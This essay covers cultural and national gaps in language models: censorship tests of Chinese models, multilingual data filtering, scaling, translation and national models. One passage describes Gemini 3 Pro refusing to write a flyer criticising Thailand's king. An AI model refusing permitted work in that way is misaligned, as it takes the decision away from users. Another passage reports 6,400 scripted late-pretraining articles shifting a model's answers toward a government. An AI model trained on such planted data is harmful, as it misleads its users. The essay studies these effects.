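The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* lists 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models, so DeepSeek's rate in English was about double the American one.

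Two months later, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking and found a larger effect of language. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The figures for Kimi and DeepSeek aren't comparable, because CAISI had added questions in between. The 7% can be reconciled with Colville and colleagues' finding that the downloadable version of Kimi followed the official line closely, because they asked a small number of questions about especially sensitive subjects, while CAISI averaged over a larger set.

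These evaluations have a political purpose. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented the DeepSeek results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". The measurements can still be accurate, but the purpose affects what they cover. The test measures only the repetition of Chinese Communist Party talking points, so a model that repeated every claim of the American government could still get a perfect score. The test can show that DeepSeek has a particular fault, but not that American models are less biased overall.

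The results also apply only to the versions tested. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, it reported on capability and cost but not on censorship.

### When a national label is useful

A national label is useful when it stands for something specific that the models share. For example, anyone can read the rules behind the legal duty China imposes and predict which subjects a Chinese service will avoid. In Pan and Xu's test, even ChatGLM refused more often than any American model. A newspaper choosing a model to summarise human rights reports therefore has good reason to test a Chinese one especially carefully. The label matters much less to a cookery website, since the CEIAS experiment found that Chinese models answered questions about other countries' food without difficulty.

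Even a well-founded country label doesn't establish how a particular model will behave. Colville and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 could discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages, while the newer Qwen3 refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered. The newspaper would therefore need to test the exact version and host it planned to use, in its readers' language. The label "American" is even less useful for predicting political refusals. In the Oversight Board's study, American companies' models refused anywhere from none to more than half of the requests to criticise restrictive governments.

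Blaming a failure on a model's country of origin is misleading when it treats a government's rule as a trait of a people. For example, a Chinese cultural aversion to confrontation is a poor explanation for DeepSeek's silence about dissidents, because the dissidents are Chinese too, and so are many of the people whose writing the censors delete. Chinese speakers also suffer most from the refusals, because the models refuse more often in Chinese. A student in Chengdu who has never heard of Liu Xiaobo has no reason to doubt an answer that calls Liu a Japanese scientist.

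## What narrows the gaps, and at what cost?

Developers can address a blind spot at several stages, from gathering text to answering a question. For the user in Nairobi who asks when tax returns are due and gets the American deadline, a developer could collect more Kenyan text, loosen a filter that deletes Kenyan tax pages, give those pages more weight in training, or pay Kenyans to write and rate answers. After training, a search tool could fetch the Kenyan tax authority's website, or the user could add "I live in Kenya". These last two remedies are cheap and work immediately, but search needs a good page to fetch, and the added sentence helps only if the model has already learned the answer. The changes made before or during training cost more, and some improve the model in one language but make it worse in another.

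### Text that crawlers miss

Much of what a country has written is in official reports, scanned books and scientific papers rather than on ordinary web pages. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) gathers about two trillion tokens of such material, all out of copyright or openly licensed. About 407 billion of the tokens come from government, legal and financial documents. The researchers compared the collection with the thousand largest sites in FineWeb and found that less than 2% of pages overlapped, partly because they had sought out large PDF files, while most crawls collect web pages.

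Two small models trained on the collection performed about as well as others of their size, so it is a usable substitute for web text, though not necessarily a better source on local life. It is also skewed. Only nine languages have at least ten billion tokens, and the heritage texts come only from institutions in the United States and the European Union. Those texts are mostly old because their copyright had to expire first. A European library may hold many nineteenth-century books about Bengal but few by Bengalis, so a model could learn much about Bengal from the colonisers' point of view.

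### Filters that suit Arabic

*Fanar* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team in Qatar built a family of Arabic and English models and reworked filtering rules made for English. One rule used for the C4 corpus keeps a page only if it has at least three paragraphs of 200 characters or more. The team found a good Arabic article that would fail because only one of its paragraphs was long enough. Arabic writers usually leave out short vowels, so the same paragraph takes fewer characters in Arabic than in English.

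The team took 20 common measures of quality, such as the proportion of symbols to words, and changed them to recognise Arabic punctuation, digits and vowel marks. To choose the cut-offs, they sorted documents into ten groups by their score on each measure and read a hundred random samples from each group. They found, for example, that they could catch many advertisements by removing pages in which fewer than 20% of the words were distinct.

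Test models trained on the filtered text scored about four points higher on an Arabic translation of HellaSwag than models trained on text filtered with the method used for Jais, an earlier Arabic model. The comparison covers the whole filter, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reworked rules. Because the test is a translation, it also measures little knowledge of Arab customs.

Two later steps could bring back some of the old problems. One removed the 5% of text that a simple model of Modern Standard Arabic predicted least well, which may have excluded writing in dialect. The other removed about 20% of the text as having little educational value. It used a classifier trained on ratings from Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so those ratings helped determine the Qatari model's training data.

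Nobody could read samples in a thousand languages, so *FineWeb2* set filtering cut-offs from each language's own statistics, after training 207 test models to choose the method. The resulting corpus produced better models than earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages, though in some languages a filter designed by experts in that language still did better.

The developers also tried to remove pages in a widely used language that had been misfiled under a smaller, closely related one. For each affected language, they listed words that are common in it and rare elsewhere, then removed pages containing none of them. This filter was too strict for English-based pidgins, so they restored rejected pages whose web addresses mentioned the language. *DCAD-2000* reports that searching for documents that look abnormal, instead of using fixed cut-offs, improved test scores by 3% to 10% but took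 more computing.

### How many languages fit in one model?

All the languages in a model share the same parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. If the model stays the same size, adding languages leaves less room for each, and researchers call the resulting loss of quality the curse of multilinguality. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured it in 774 training experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters. They fitted this formula to the loss, the average penalty for each prediction:

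L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

Here K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens per language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and the other values come from the experiments. The exponent φ was 0.11, so covering more languages requires a larger model. But ψ was −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own as languages are added, because the model also learns from the others.

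Suppose a developer has a model with two billion parameters, trained on ten billion tokens in each of 50 languages, and wants to cover 200 languages without losing quality. The researchers estimate that the model must be 1.4 times as large, or 2.8 billion parameters, and that the total text must grow 2.74 times, from 500 billion tokens to 1.37 trillion. That is 6.85 billion tokens per language, 32% less than before. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of text, so the new model takes about 3.8 times as much computation to train.

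The estimate assumes equal amounts of fresh text in every language, but most of the 150 new languages would have far fewer than 6.85 billion tokens. A developer can repeat scarce text, though each repetition helps less. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that a model tolerates substantially more repetition when the scarce text is mixed with plentiful general text.

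*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche et al., 2025), however, found almost no curse of multilinguality. The researchers trained models with three billion parameters on between 25 and 400 languages, always with 40 billion tokens of English out of 100 billion. The English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When the researchers gave small languages more than their natural share of the text, the English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707.

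The two studies can be reconciled because they divided the training text differently. In the natural mix, the last few hundred languages supply so little text that they barely reduce English's share, whereas Longpre and colleagues gave every language an equal share. The loss to other languages depends on how much of the mix an added language takes up. A developer can add a language with little loss by giving it almost no text, but the model will then be of little use to its speakers.

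Foroutan and colleagues also found that English harms a model's performance in other languages less than its share of the corpus suggests. When they kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top, performance in those languages hardly dropped, even when English reached 60% of the total. When they fixed the total, performance began to drop once English passed about 40%. The Fanar team found a similar trade-off in tests with small models. Training on 70% Arabic and 20% English raised scores on the Arabic test by two points but lowered English scores by six, so the team began training its model with more English and later raised the Arabic share from 40% to 50%.

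Another way to make room is a mixture of experts, a model that stores many alternative blocks of parameters and uses only a few for each token. Adding blocks takes more memory but little extra computing per token. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on 12 languages with models trained on 200, giving the original 12 the same amount of text in both. The extra languages raised the loss in the original 12 by 0.080 in an ordinary model and by 0.0135, or 83% less, in a model with 32 experts. This means that adding the languages lowered the probability given to each correct token by about 8% on average in the ordinary model and about 1% in the model with 32 experts.

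These were small models, and their average results hid declines in some languages. In one comparison, Dag and colleagues expanded a model from 50 languages to 200. Returning the average loss in the original 50 to its old level took 1.92 times the original computing, but 32 of those languages were still worse off. Restoring all 50 took 2.32 times the original computing. A developer who promises that new languages won't harm old ones should therefore say whether that means the average or every language.

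### Which languages help each other

To test whether one language helps a model learn another, Longpre and colleagues trained models on equal parts of two languages and counted the tokens they needed to match a model trained only on the target language. A two-language model that needs exactly twice as many tokens scores zero, because the second language has neither helped nor hurt. A positive score means it helped, and a negative score means it hurt. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39, so on average the second language hurt, but less when the two shared a script.

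English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Help was often one-sided, and Urdu and Pashto had negative scores with every other language. The researchers measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest.

Foroutan and colleagues trained models on smaller Slavic languages, such as Belarusian and Ukrainian, with English or Russian as the main language. The two worked about equally well until the main language made up more than half of the text, when Russian became slightly better. Combining them worked best. This gives developers a technical reason to train a Ukrainian model on a lot of Russian text. But the comparison used loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, not whether the added text describes Crimea as annexed or "rejoined".

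### Translated and machine-written text

Translation is a quick way to get more text. Machine translations of English books, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles make up 49.3 billion of Fanar's 410 billion Arabic tokens, or 12%. That is more than the native news, books and encyclopedias combined. Annotators compared three translation systems on samples of scientific papers, and in 18% of cases they judged none of the translations good.

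Even a perfect translation keeps the subject matter of the original. This does little harm with a physics paper, because heat flows the same way in Doha as in Boston, but a translated American novel may teach a model to write fluent Arabic about American customs, such as brides wearing white. Langlais and colleagues left machine translation out of Common Corpus altogether. A more practical rule would be to translate material that is true everywhere and collect local writing about everything else.

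Machine-written text also carries over the habits of the model that wrote it. The Fanar team used Fanar and several open models to write some of its post-training examples. In the last phase of pretraining, the team also included Wikipedia facts rewritten as multiple-choice questions, which it says was meant to improve benchmark results. Scores on an Arabic exam rose strongly after that phase, and some of the rise may come from practice with the format.

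### Ratings, retrieved pages and country names

After pretraining, ratings from local people can narrow the gaps if the answers they rate differ enough, as the deliberately varied replies did in the study behind Community Alignment. But improving a model for one group can make it worse for another. Training the Polish model Bielik on Americans' answers made it about 50% worse at imitating Chinese people.

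Finding raters is also expensive, so some developers ask users instead. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that researchers on the Swiss model Apertus will receive voluntary feedback from users of Proton's assistant, Lumo. People who choose a Swiss assistant and volunteer their opinions may not be typical even of Swiss people.

Retrieval gives a model local sources when it answers, which suits facts that change or that few people write down. Fanar answers religious questions with text from websites its developers consider authoritative, and checks factual claims against Wikipedia. By choosing the websites, the developers also choose an interpretation of Islam. A bad source can make answers worse, as state media articles often did in the test by Li and colleagues, which used Wikipedia as its standard. Wikipedia isn't neutral either,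 since its Arabic edition leaned more Western than the other Arabic corpora that Naous and colleagues compared.

Naming the country takes almost no effort. In the DiSCo test, it led models to choose the local option about half the time, but British users still got suitable answers more often than Nigerian users did.

### National and regional models

Several governments and universities have combined these remedies in models of their own. Apertus comes from two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. SEA-LION, from AI Singapore, covers South-East Asian languages. Chile led the work on Latam-GPT, which came out in February 2026. Gabriel Boric, then Chile's president, called it "strategic and urgent" for Latin America to take part in developing AI, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*.

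There is little evidence that such models now beat the largest general ones on local knowledge. Their developers mostly compare them with models of the same size. The Swiss AI Initiative describes Apertus as competitive with leading open models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Abbas and colleagues make a similar claim for Fanar. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* that Apertus has been downloaded more than four million times, but that weaknesses on key tasks limit its competitiveness. Claude Fable 5.1, a general model, scores 93.0% on MILU, which tests knowledge of India.

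Latam-GPT shows why the size of general models' training data is hard to overcome. Its Spanish and Portuguese text comes to more than 300 billion tokens, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026). Latam-GPT's backers say the two languages make up only about 6% of the text in large models. But recent large models have been trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens, according to Langlais and colleagues, and 6% of that is 840 billion to 2.2 trillion. A general model may therefore have been trained on several times as much Spanish and Portuguese as Latam-GPT. Any advantage has to come from where Latam-GPT's text was written, which is the point of the project. Linna (2026), in *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT*, describes it as a response to linguistic bias and cultural limitations.

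A local model can still be the better choice for a particular job. In October 2026 the Swiss news site persoenlich.com reported, in *Lia Rumantscha*, that Apertus had become much better at translating into Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language and a small market for any large company.

Developers of local models also have to decide whether to train from scratch or adapt an existing model. With models of two billion parameters, Longpre and colleagues found that adapting a multilingual model worked better for training runs of up to 144 billion tokens. Training from scratch became better at some point between 144 billion and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Few languages have that much text, so most national developers will do better to adapt a foreign model, but they may inherit its defaults and refusals, as the Japanese company Abeja did with Qwen. The Fanar team trained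 one model from scratch and adapted another from Google's Gemma 2. It sends questions about science and reasoning to the adapted model.

Government money alone doesn't give a national model a single-source corpus. A Qatari ministry sponsored Fanar, but about three-quarters of its Arabic text comes from the web. Some 60 institutions in 15 countries contributed to Latam-GPT, according to TeleSemana. The danger is greater in a language with little other text. If a hypothetical language had ten million pages on the web and a ministry added five million of its own, the ministry would have written a third of the corpus. Even a single helpful partner can have this effect. The organisation that represents Romansh speakers says its translation system contributed to the improvement in Apertus. If it did so by producing training text, one body's choices of vocabulary could shape how the model writes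 a language with several regional written forms.

The order of the training data also matters. Developers often save their most trusted text for the end, when it has the most influence, and Fanar's final phase used about 100 billion selected tokens. In the experiment by Waight and colleagues, 6,400 scripted articles at the end of pretraining were enough to make a model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government. A ministry that supplied a small part of a corpus could therefore have a large effect if its documents were used last. Apertus offers some protection against this because its developers publish the training data, so outsiders can count how much text came from each source.

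### Local answers and stereotypes

Some people object that a model that adapts to a country will treat everyone there as the same person. Suppose, hypothetically, that 70% of people in a country would advise a daughter against taking a job far from her parents. A model that always follows the national majority fails the other 30%, who may most need another opinion. Existing evidence supports this worry. Stories that language models write about India usually misrepresent something. In one survey, people in different regions of India disagreed about most of the customs covered. In *IndoBias*, adding local-language text usually made a model more prone to stereotypes.

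But a model that ignores the user's country still has a default, and if it tells every daughter to take the job, it fails the 70% instead. A better reply to the objection is to adapt facts to the country more readily than values. A Kenyan user needs the Kenyan tax deadline whatever they think about family duty. The participants in PRISM seem to have wanted something similar, since they rated factual accuracy far above having a model reflect their own values. On questions of value, a model can ask what matters to the user or set out more than one view, though this makes its answers longer and less decisive.

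The division isn't always clear. Some governments treat whether Crimea belongs to Russia as a question of fact, while others find the question insulting. A model that adapts its map to the user's location sides with different governments for different users.

Censorship raises the same problem more sharply, because a country's speech laws are also local facts. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer criticising the king of Thailand, it cited a law that could put someone in prison. A warning about that law would have let a protester in Bangkok decide whether to take the risk, whereas the refusal took that decision away. A historian in Brazil who wants the same criticism for a lecture needs neither the warning nor the refusal. A company that operates under such a law may have no choice about what it withholds, but it can tell users that the law is the reason.
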